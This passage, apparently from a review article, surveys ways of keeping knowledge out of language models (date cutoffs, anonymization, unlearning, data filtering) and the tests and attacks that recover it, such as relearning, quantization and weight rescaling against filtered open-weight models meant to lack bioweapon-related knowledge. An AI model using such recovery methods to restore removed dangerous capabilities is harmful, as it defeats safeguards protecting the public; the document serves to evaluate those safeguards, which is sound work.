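A simpler method is to leave the text alone and tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. The answer is then missing from the prompt but may still be in the model's weights. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found that declaring a past date changed what most models said about their knowledge but hardly changed their accuracy. With a declared date, the share of GPT-5's answers that claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the share fell from 63% to zero, with no meaningful change in accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed prior knowledge more often with the date than without it.

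The resulting bias can be large. For events inside its knowledge window, GPT-5 presented 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of those were correct. For later events, its accuracy was 39%. If the two sets of questions were equally difficult, knowing the outcome raised accuracy by 43 percentage points. The gap for DeepSeek-V3.2 was 6 points (38% against 32%), so a researcher cannot correct for the bias by subtracting a standard amount.

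*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 settled questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and found that instructing models to ignore what they know does not work. If the instruction worked, models would do equally well on questions settled before and after their training data ended. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) proposes checking whether a model follows such an instruction in economic forecasts by moving the stated cutoff into the past while keeping the statistics in the prompt the same.

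*Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) describes a way to detect the bias in market data. Let s be the score that a model gives to a piece of news, y the company's later performance, and B a variable that is 1 before the model's knowledge cutoff and 0 afterwards. The researcher fits

y = a + b·s + c·B + d·(s·B)

If news predicts performance equally well in both periods, d should be zero. A positive d means that the scores predict better in the period when the model could have known the outcome. The test assumes that the predictive value of news is stable, and a change in the market could make that assumption false.

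Comparisons like these also need the right cutoff date, and the dates companies publish are unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that mentioned a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on November 15, 2023, when a system prompt stated that its knowledge ended that month. Officials did not announce the meeting until November 8. The paper recommends using the model's release date as a safer limit, although a later change to the system prompt can add newer information.

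Search tools can give a model information from after the cutoff even when its weights contain none. For example, a web page with an old date may include later edits. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) guards against this by filtering search results by date, having a language model check their content for later information, limiting its data tools to the period before the cutoff, and blocking the sites that publish the answers. Later information that gets past these filters is a true leak, unlike a model's recognition of a masked company.

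### Why better models weaken the barrier

Anonymizing a text becomes less effective over time because the models that read it improve. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, an open-weight model called Laya chose the right company from masked news in 32% of cases, barely above the baseline, while commercial models recognized the company much more often from the same kind of news. A researcher who tested the mask only on Laya would have thought it nearly perfect.

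A better model has more skill and more background knowledge. Skill lets it extract more about the secret from the same text. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the mutual information between the text and the secret stays fixed, but the usable information grows as the class of readers expands. Background knowledge matters because a detail such as a store count identifies a company only to a reader who knows how many stores each company has. If S is the secret, P is the permitted text and K is what the model learned in training, the limit on proxy inference is I(S; P, K), which is never smaller than I(S; P) and may be much larger. A designer who examines only the text cannot calculate this limit.

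A failed attempt to identify somebody is therefore weak evidence that the next model will fail. This is also true when a person made the attempt, as the radiologists' difficulty with race shows.

### Coarser data, fewer correlates, limited outputs

A designer can lower the limit itself by making the permitted information coarser, for example by replacing an exact store count with "several thousand", but this can also remove information the task needs. *Anonymization and Information Loss* discusses a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. That is half a percent of the workforce if the company employs 2 million people but half of it if the company employs 20,000, so a model that cannot see which company it is may misread the news. Coarsening works even less well for X-rays. Banerjee and colleagues could suppress race prediction only by degrading the images so much that they expected diagnosis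 to suffer severely too.

Removing specific correlates is more selective. Sutariya and Petersen trained a diagnostic network on one frontal image per patient, randomly rotating and flipping the images. Race could be predicted from the network's features with an AUC of only 0.64, far below the figures Banerjee and colleagues reported. This fits the finding in *Drop the shortcuts* that random changes to training images make race harder to detect and improve fairness. Sutariya and Petersen then tried to remove more of the signal by blacking out everything except the lungs and their surroundings, or by cropping the image to a box around the lungs. The table gives results for patients from a different hospital.

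| Images | AUC for race | AUC for diagnosis | Average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropped | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |

Blacking out hid race best, but it reduced accuracy the most and did not narrow the difference between groups. Cropping barely reduced accuracy. On patients from the original hospital, however, neither method made race noticeably harder to detect, so the benefit of cropping is less certain than Sutariya and Petersen suggest.

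Methods that remove group information during training have a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues found that these methods could nearly equalize error rates between groups at the hospital that supplied the training data, but sometimes made the models' probabilities less reliable. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient attribute, models that were fairer at that hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere.

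The last option is to restrict the output. Under statistical parity, every outcome is equally likely for members of the protected group and for the population as a whole. Nobody can then infer membership from the outcome alone, however many proxies the input contains. Dwork and colleagues show that this protection does not extend to subgroups. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have HIV and that 10 of those 100 have AIDS. An advertising system puts the 10 people with AIDS in one category with 90 of the 900 people without HIV. The category holds 10% of the people with HIV and 10% of those without it, so it satisfies parity for HIV. An advertiser that refuses to deal with anyone in the category still excludes everyone with AIDS and loses only a tenth of its customers without HIV.

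Dwork and colleagues propose instead that a system treat similar people similarly. Let d(x, y) measure how different two people are for the task at hand, and let M(x) be the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person x. The system must satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is a distance between probabilities. Differential privacy is a special case, with databases in place of people. The rule limits the effect of any proxy that d does not count as a relevant difference, but somebody has to define d, which the paper calls one of the most challenging parts of the approach.

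Restricting a model's outputs often requires knowing the attribute that fairness through unawareness would delete. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the cut-off score for each patient group before retraining a model, which requires knowing each patient's group. Gichoya and colleagues recommend that medical image collections record self-reported race where possible, so that auditors can compare a model's errors across groups.

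## Recovery tests on models after unlearning

Masking a prompt doesn't remove what a model has already learned. When the withheld information is in the weights, as it was for many of the forecasting models, a designer can train a new model without it or change the existing model's weights, which is called unlearning. Unlearning is much cheaper, but it may make the knowledge harder to reach without removing it. Researchers test for this by trying to recover the knowledge.

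### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, set out the usual definition. Let A be a training procedure, S the training data and F the forget set, the part of S whose influence the model should lose. Training involves random choices, so A(S) is a distribution over possible models. An unlearning procedure M is exact if its result has the same distribution as a model retrained without F:

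M(A(S), S, F) ~ A(S \ F)

Exact unlearning produces a model that nobody could tell from one retrained without the removed data. Retraining from scratch achieves this by definition, but it costs too much to repeat for every deletion request. Approximate unlearning requires only that the distributions of unlearned and retrained models be close, by a measure with the same form as differential privacy. The methods commonly used on large language models do not guarantee this closeness.

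Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal for a fact instead of a set of documents. Let Y be the answer to a question that is practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. Then U removes the fact if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

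In other words, if the true answer had been different, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different.

The two definitions can conflict. If F is one encyclopedia page about the World Health Organization, a model retrained without that page will be free of its influence but will still have learned the date from many other pages.

### Three approximate methods

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give short formulas for the main methods. Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. If π(x) is the probability that the model assigns to a text x, the method minimizes

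L = E[log π(x)]

over the forget set, which makes those texts less and less likely. The loss has no lower limit, so training can go on damaging the model after it has stopped producing the texts. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, found that pure gradient ascent reduced a small Llama model's accuracy to zero on the topics it was meant to forget and also on related topics it was meant to keep. Developers therefore usually add ordinary training on a retain set of material the model should still know.

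Negative preference optimization borrows from preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, and treats the forget texts as the disfavoured answers. With π₀(x) for the original model's probability, σ for the logistic function and β for a constant, its loss is

L = −(2/β) E[log σ(−β log(π(x)/π₀(x)))]

If r is the ratio π(x)/π₀(x), the gradient from each text is 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times as strong as in gradient ascent. It starts at full strength and, with β = 1, falls to about 2% of that once the text is a hundred times less likely, so the method slows down where gradient ascent would continue.

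Representation misdirection, or RMU, works on hidden states instead of outputs. It minimizes

L = E[Σₜ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²]

where h(t) is the hidden state at token t in a chosen layer, u is a random vector and c sets its length. When the model reads a forget text, its states move toward a vector that means nothing, so later layers have little to work with. A second term keeps the states for other texts close to their original values.

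### Retraining without teaching the answer

A relearning test briefly retrains the unlearned model and checks whether the removed knowledge returns faster than a model could learn it from scratch. The main difficulty is that the retraining may itself teach the knowledge. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested a model that answers questions about pictures. They made it forget three celebrities, then retrained it on some of the pictures it was supposed to have forgotten. With one unlearning method, retraining on 1% of the pictures undid more than 80% of the forgetting. But each picture came with the original model's answer, usually the person's name, so the model could have learned the three names from the retraining examples.

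One solution is to run the same retraining on a model that never had the data. Hsu and colleagues did this with image classifiers, which are small enough to train twice. A classifier trained without the images to be forgotten needed about 17 passes through them to match the original model's performance on them. A classifier that had unlearned them, through gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the other images, needed one pass. This difference is good evidence of leftover knowledge. Classifiers from two other unlearning methods had not caught up after 30 passes. They had become harder to train on the images than a classifier that had never been trained on them, so slow recovery does not prove that an unlearned model matches one trained without the data.

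Large language models rarely have such a counterpart to compare against. Deeb and Roger instead split the facts that a model had unlearned into two sets, T and V, chosen so that knowing T does not help in guessing V. They retrained the model on T and tested it on V. The retraining data does not include the facts in V, so if the model recovers them, they must still have been in the weights.

The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and divided each collection of multiple-choice questions into five groups of 157. Four groups served as T and the fifth as V. Three collections covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and questions about hazardous subjects. They measured

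recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T)

The recovery rate's denominator also involves retraining, so practice with the question format benefits both models. The recovery rate was above 88% on all three collections for RMU, for gradient ascent with a retain term, and for a method that trains the model on wrong answers. The settings used reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by at most 5%. With stronger unlearning, accuracy on the historical dates after retraining remained high even when RMU had reduced the model's performance on other material to 25%.

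The recovery rate includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model answers 70% of four-choice questions correctly. A recovery rate of 88% then means an accuracy of 61.6%. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both accuracies, the model has still recovered 81% of its knowledge. A model that has lost all its knowledge would score about 25% by guessing, giving a recovery rate of about 36%.

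The results differed for a fourth collection, random birthdays of invented people, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, which is close to complete removal. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is therefore easy to reverse. If so, tests on invented facts overstate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining.

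The contrast also raises a doubt about the main result, because only the birthdays are certain to be independent of each other. A model that had never learned them reached at most 31.2% after retraining on T. Learning some historical dates or exam questions might help a model a little with the others. But the years of some events seem unlikely to reveal most of the rest, and RMU's high recovery rate on the birthdays shows that the test can find hidden facts that are certain to be independent.

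To check that the test also detects selective hiding, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the facts were still present. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers until it reached 98% accuracy, then applied unlearning only to the second half to make it hide some people's birthdays while still giving others'. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The test could still miss facts if the unlearning hid each one in a separate part of the model, so a low recovery rate does not prove removal.

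### Rephrasing, unrelated training and rounding

The simplest test that needs no access to the forgotten material is to rephrase the question. Singh and colleagues wrote 100 questions about five lesser-known historical topics, such as the Salem witch trials and the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. They asked each question in 15 additional wordings, with and without a few unrelated solved questions before it, and counted a fact as remembered if the model answered any version correctly. This raised the measured accuracy of unlearned models by up to 43 percentage points compared with asking each question once. It also raised the original model's accuracy by 31 points, because any model is more likely to give at least one right answer when it has more attempts. Only part of the increase therefore comes from unlearning that worked for the original wording but not for others.

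Lin and colleagues found a larger gap when they changed the kind of question. After one unlearning method, the model failed to name the celebrity in 94% of pictures, but it failed in only 7% when asked whether the picture showed that person. The correct answer to the second question seems to have always been "yes", so a general tendency to agree could explain some of this gap, but the original model also nearly always said yes. Recognizing a name is easier than producing it, so a test that only requires producing the name will miss this kind of knowledge.

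Retraining on unrelated facts avoids the re-teaching problem because the new examples do not contain the answers. Singh and colleagues retrained their models on 200 general-knowledge questions and, separately, on questions about topics close to the unlearned ones, such as other space missions for a model that had unlearned the Challenger disaster. The table gives the share of unlearned facts that the models recalled under the strict count, after the longer of two unlearning runs. The original model recalled 76%. Singh and colleagues designed JensUn, while the refusal method uses a more common measure to train the model toward a fixed refusal.

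| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated training | After training on nearby topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| Refusal method | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

In the first two rows, training on examples that did not mention the lost knowledge restored more than half of it. A company that fine-tunes such a model for customer service could therefore undo the unlearning by accident. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, however, retraining on unrelated pictures brought back none of the names and made the model worse at recognizing the celebrities it was supposed to remember.

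Rounding a model's weights can also restore unlearned knowledge. Engineers often round weights to four or eight bits each to save memory. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.48, rounding to one decimal place makes both values 0.5 and erases the change. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which lower precision brought back knowledge after several unlearning methods. This test uses no training data, so it cannot teach the model anything.

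### Why knowledge survives

Xiao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the states vary most. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and a long tail of minor ones accounts for the rest. Unlearning mainly changed the states along the dominant directions. For each direction v, the researchers then measured how much of the change a round of retraining reversed:

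recovery ratio = ⟨hᵤ − hᵣ, v⟩ / ⟨hᵤ − hₒ, v⟩

Here hₒ is the state in the original model, hᵤ the state after unlearning and hᵣ the state after retraining. If unlearning moves the state from 10 to 2 along some direction and retraining moves it back to 9.2, the ratio is 7.2/8, or 90%. The ratio was often above 90% for dominant directions and much lower for minor ones.

A simplified model of training, which treats the network as linear in small weight changes, predicts this pattern. In it, the recovery ratio after n steps of retraining is about

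1 − exp(−c·s²·n)

where s² is the variance along the direction and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only 2.3% along the second. Different texts share the dominant directions, so retraining on some forgotten facts also moves the states for others, which fits Deeb and Roger's results.

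Another approach reads the hidden states directly. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, tested whether the states reveal that a text belongs to the forget set. Let Y be 1 if it does and 0 if not, B the hidden state in the original model and U the state after unlearning. They split the information about Y into parts:

I(Y; B) = unique to B + shared

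I(Y; U) = unique to U + shared

Unlearning removed the information found only in the original model, B, and left the information that both models share. The shared information was estimated by training one simple probe on each model and requiring the two probes to make the same predictions. For a Llama model fine-tuned on invented authors, 0.41 bits remained after gradient ascent, 0.26 after negative preference optimization and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 bits in a model retrained without the forget set.

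The exact figures may not be reliable. The original model is the same for every method, so by the first equation the removed and remaining information should add up to the same total, but the totals are 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU. The comparison with the retrained model is more convincing because the gap is so large. The remaining information also correlated with how well other tests could reverse the unlearning. For fine-tuning on the Llama model, the coefficient was 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data.

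RMU did best in Goel and colleagues' audit, yet Deeb and Roger could recover most of the pretraining knowledge it hid. This is probably because the audit examines hidden states, while the retraining test depends on weights. RMU scrambles the hidden states produced by a text it is meant to forget, so a probe can detect little in them, but the weights that encode the facts may be almost intact. Deeb and Roger similarly note that probes do badly on RMU models even though other methods can still extract the answers. The audit also tests only whether a text was in the fine-tuning data, not what the model remembers of its content.

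Hsu and colleagues found traces of forgotten images in the behaviour of image classifiers. An unlearned classifier m and a retrained one a may treat a forgotten image in the same way but differ on slightly altered copies of it. For an image x with the correct label y, the researchers define residual knowledge as

r(x, y) = Pr[m(x′) = y] / Pr[a(x′) = y]

where x′ is a random copy of x within a small distance. If the unlearned classifier labels 90 of 100 altered copies correctly and the retrained one labels 60, the ratio is 1.5. On a standard set of small photographs, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge under changes too small for a person to notice.

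A ratio above 1 for a single image is weak evidence, because two classifiers retrained separately without the image would also disagree on some altered copies, and one of them would then appear to remember it. A high average over the whole forget set would be more informative. Hsu and colleagues also prove that some disagreement near the images is unavoidable with approximate unlearning. But the proof assumes that the two classifiers agree on no more than half of all possible inputs, which seems unlikely for two good classifiers. Their experiments covered only image classifiers, so it is unclear how common the effect is in language models.

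### Claims of durable unlearning

The best evidence that unlearning can last comes from JensUn, which trains a model to answer "No idea" to the forget questions. Its loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions are from their average. At first the model gives the word "No" almost no probability. If that probability is 0.001, the gradient on the output scores has a size of about 2 with the usual loss and about 0.007 with this one. Training therefore starts with small changes and disturbs the rest of the model less. The finished model's general answers were almost as good as the original's, scoring 0.48 in a comparison that counted wins and ties, where 0.5 means equal quality.

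Singh and colleagues tested JensUn in all the ways described above. After the standard run, the unlearned model answered none of the 100 questions under any wording. After a longer run, it answered none when its weights were rounded to eight or four bits. Training on nearby topics restored 23% of the facts after the shorter run and 3% after the longer one.

They then used a method similar to Deeb and Roger's, retraining the model on two of the five forgotten topics and testing it on the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. They also retrained on part of a single topic, the Salem witch trials, which had 20 questions. The model answered 0 of the other 18 questions correctly after retraining on 2, 1 of the other 15 after retraining on 5, and 1 of the other 10 after retraining on 10.

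These figures are low, given that the original model knew about three quarters of the answers, but the samples are small. Nine out of 60 is 15%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 26%. One out of 10 is compatible with a true rate as high as 40%. The retraining also used at most 40 of the forgotten questions, while Deeb and Roger used 628.

How well unlearning holds up depends on the amount and kind of retraining. RMU looked fairly durable in Singh and colleagues' tests, where unrelated training raised its score only from 11% to 14%. In Deeb and Roger's test, however, retraining on hundreds of the forgotten facts brought back more than 88% of the accuracy. JensUn has passed a test that was harder than the one RMU passed but easier than the one RMU failed.

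Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's test on their own unlearning method. Retraining reverses changes along the dominant directions first, so their method removes those directions from the loss and makes the model unlearn along the minor ones. They added it to two earlier techniques. The first, the base method, pushes the outputs of some layers away from their original directions. The second, a filter by Sondej and Yang, removes dominant directions from each weight update. The table gives accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, compared with about 25% for guessing.

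| Questions | Original model | Base method | With filter | With filter and new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 64.0% | 58.8% | 29.7% | 26.4% |
| Cyberattacks | 57.6% | 55.8% | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| Historical dates | 68.4% | 51.5% | 39.4% | 30.9% |

For biology, accuracy before retraining was 22.8%, so retraining brought back almost nothing. Most of the improvement came from the existing filter, and a smaller part from the new loss. To check that the dominant directions were responsible, Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of random directions from the loss instead. Accuracy after retraining was then 37.6% on the cyberattack questions and 29.7% on the biology questions, about the same as with the filter alone. The new loss also reduced recovery in Gemma and Qwen models. However, Xiao and colleagues' formula for the recovery ratio suggests that minor directions do recover,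 slowly, if retraining continues. They argue that the training signal along those directions would average out before they recovered, but their experiments do not settle this.

The designers of JensUn and of the new loss ran these tests themselves, and earlier claims of durability have held up poorly when others tested them. RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's harmful representations to resist fine-tuning, failed when Deeb and Roger retrained a model supplied by RepNoise's designers. After an extensive search over training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as by fine-tuning the original model. Another proposal, sharpness-aware minimization, looks for weights where the loss stays low under small changes, so that such changes should not undo the unlearning. Xiao and colleagues found its benefits inconsistent. When Singh and colleagues tested it, retraining raised accuracy on the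 forgotten facts from 15% to 58%, but they had not got the method to work well on their questions to begin with.

Passing tests on outputs does not predict whether unlearning will withstand retraining. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) describes a method that makes a model's predictions on the texts it should forget more uncertain and stops once they are uncertain enough. The method held up well against rephrased questions, prompts designed to get around restrictions, automated searches for such prompts, and attempts to detect which texts had been in the training data. But the researchers report that it degrades when the model is retrained on the forgotten data. They suspect this is because the method changes the weights only just enough to remove traces of the data from the output.

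### Deletion requests and dangerous capabilities

A person who asks a company to delete their data wants the model that would have existed without it, so exact unlearning is the right standard. A recovery test can show that a method falls short of this standard, because if independent facts return after retraining, the method did not remove them. But a negative result does not show that the data is gone. The test also needs hundreds of facts that a model has unlearned together, and one person's record may contain only a few. The company would have to test its method on many other records and assume that the result also holds for that person's.

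A low score on the forgotten material can be a sign of failure. On a benchmark of invented authors, a small Llama model retrained without the forget set gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.166, because some were partly guessable. After unlearning with BLADE, the average was 0.002. BLADE therefore got a higher overall benchmark score than the retrained model (0.808 to 0.655), even though the two models were easy to tell apart. An unusually low score on questions about one person can reveal that the person asked for deletion. For a deletion request, the unlearned model should do neither better nor worse on such questions than the retrained one.

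For a dangerous capability, what matters is how much work someone would need to restore it. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and does not offer fine-tuning, users can only prompt the model, so tests with rephrased prompts cover much of the risk. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, and some of those people will have the documents it was made to forget. Re-teaching the model is then part of the threat rather than a flaw in the test. BLADE's weakness under retraining and the quick return of the celebrities' names therefore count fully against the unlearning methods, whether the knowledge was still in the weights or the model learned it again.

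Even exact unlearning, which retrains a model without certain documents, does not prevent the model from learning from them later. The model might also acquire the capability from other documents. Deeb and Roger's test does not cover skills such as programming, because a skill does not divide into independent facts. A model that fails multiple-choice questions about biology may still help with laboratory work. A developer who wants to publish the weights needs to know how much data and computing power it takes to restore the capability, compared with teaching it to a model that never had it.

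## Models trained without the withheld data

A model trained from scratch without certain documents cannot contain anything that appeared only in them. But a filter can miss some of those documents, and the remaining data may still imply what the filter removed.

### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, mostly web text. They wanted the models to lack knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They tested for that knowledge indirectly with WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects such as virology.

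Another language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects. The filter flagged any document containing at least two of the terms. The strong version deleted every flagged document, removing 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a short final stage. In a weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and restored those it classified as harmless, so only 4.96% of that stage's documents were removed. The complete filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

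Multiple-choice questions can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

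They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens about the withheld subjects, in 10,000 steps that took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that scrambles a trained model's hidden states when it processes harmful material.

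The filter did not stop the models from using the information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because they could still understand the facts they had not been trained on. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers could take advantage of this weakness by giving only trusted users access to a database of the withheld material.

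O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as toxic language. Other researchers trained models on data filtered for toxicity, and these models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data.

Sorting the documents is the weak point. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the documents on the withheld subject, but it deleted more than 8% of the data, and only 44% of what it deleted was on that subject. In a corpus of a million documents, this filter would delete about 80,000, including about 45,000 harmless ones, and miss about 700 on the withheld subject.

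### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page, although a model may learn something from just a few words on it. GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in its English training documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) cite this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and propose filtering individual tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, withholding medicine while trying to preserve biology.

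To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's hidden states into features that people can often interpret. They found 600 medical features in an existing model and marked a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active. The label could spread to neighbouring tokens, so the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would count as medical, not only "catheter". They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to sort the training data.

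Rathi and Radford tried two ways of withholding the marked medical tokens. Loss masking lets the model read the tokens but doesn't train it to predict them, while removal replaces them with a placeholder. Loss masking is the weaker barrier because the tokens can still influence the hidden states from which the model learns to predict the words that follow. In the largest models, removal took about four times as much fine-tuning to undo as loss masking did.

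Removal also produced a 7,000-fold slowdown on medical text. Rathi and Radford estimated that an unfiltered model could match their largest filtered model's average prediction loss on medical papers with about one seven-thousandth of the training computing power. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold.

They trained each model on a number of tokens proportional to its size, so the computing power grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A factor of 7,000 in computing power therefore corresponds to a factor of √7,000 ≈ 84 in size. By this measure, a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters has as much medical knowledge as an unfiltered one with about 21 million. The smallest model they trained had 61 million, so the factor of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the trend below the range they tested. However, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models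 widened steadily with size, and other tests also found little medical knowledge in the filtered models. They scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

Although the filtered models had little medical knowledge, a linear probe could tell medical tokens from others almost as well in them as in unfiltered models. This ability to detect medical text is useful to a developer who wants a model to decline medical questions. After the same refusal training, the model trained with tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with documents removed also refused many ordinary requests.

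### Training against the withheld subject

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with a form of unlearning during training in *DETER*. They removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed archive until its loss on other PubMed papers matched that of an unfiltered model. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

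| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, an attacker needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning to defeat DETER as to defeat document filtering. Performance on other subjects fell only slightly, although it fell more in biology than in subjects further from medicine. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the tokens used to train the model, and every method failed within the amount of fine-tuning that Glarou and Jaggi allowed the attacker.

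One of the paper's comparisons shows that a model's apparent lack of knowledge at release can be misleading. Optimizers, the programs that update the weights, keep running averages of past gradients. When the ordinary steps and the ascent steps shared these averages, the finished model showed far less knowledge of medicine, but nearly all of the difference disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. DETER therefore keeps separate averages for the two kinds of steps.

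DETER also doesn't fully withhold the data, because the removed documents still affect the weights through the ascent steps. That may not matter when the goal is to remove a dangerous capability, but it rules the method out for deletion requests, because the company would have to keep training on the records it was asked to delete.

### What the slowdown figures measure

A 7,000-fold slowdown seems hard to reconcile with a filtered model that catches up after 0.10 million tokens, about the length of one book. Part of the difference comes from the method, since the slowdown was measured for token filtering and the 0.10 million tokens for document filtering. But in Glarou and Jaggi's test, the token-filtered model also caught up after only 0.23 million tokens.

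The main reason is that the two figures measure different things. Rathi and Radford's figure describes how little medicine a model has learned by the end of training, expressed as the compute needed to train a model from scratch to the same level. Glarou and Jaggi measured how quickly a model catches up when it already has a good command of language and is then trained only on medical papers. An adult who has never studied medicine may know no more of it than a child, but will learn to follow a medical paper much sooner.

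Rathi and Radford also ran a fine-tuning test, and its results support the same conclusion as DETER's. In their largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and almost nine times as many as undoing document filtering. They found RMU weaker than document filtering, whereas it looks slightly stronger in the table above, where Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model that was already filtered.

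Average loss on medical papers also tends to overstate recovery. A model can lower it by learning how such papers are worded and laid out, and a single book's worth of papers cannot contain most of medicine. In DETER, the suppressed model matched the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed after 2.09 million tokens. When Glarou and Jaggi continued training to about 16 million tokens, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to specific questions, and their filtered models resisted recovery for far longer.

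Even with one measure, the speed of relearning depends on the attacker's method. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested two of the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They multiplied the weights that compute attention queries by a number α and divided the weights that compute keys by the same number. The two changes cancel in every attention score, so everything the model writes stays the same:

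(αq) · (k/α) = q · k

However, rescaling does affect fine-tuning. With plain gradient descent, it is equivalent to dividing the learning rate by α² for the query weights and multiplying it by α² for the key weights. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions after 293 updates, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
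| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, α = 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, α = 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance to relearning in *Deep Ignorance* is an artifact of how the weights are scaled. Their theoretical argument is sound. Complete filtering makes the mutual information between the weights and the removed data zero, and rescaling the weights doesn't change that, so zero mutual information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. Their experiment supports less than they claim. An attacker would look for the scaling that makes each model relearn fastest, but their table compares a filtered model rescaled to relearn faster with an unfiltered model at its original scale. Even then, a six-point gap remains on the held-out questions, though with three runs it could be chance. They also rescale the unfiltered model to relearn more slowly, which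 shows that a developer could imitate the effect of filtering, but an attacker who noticed could undo the rescaling in one pass over the weights.

### Inferring a fact from scattered evidence

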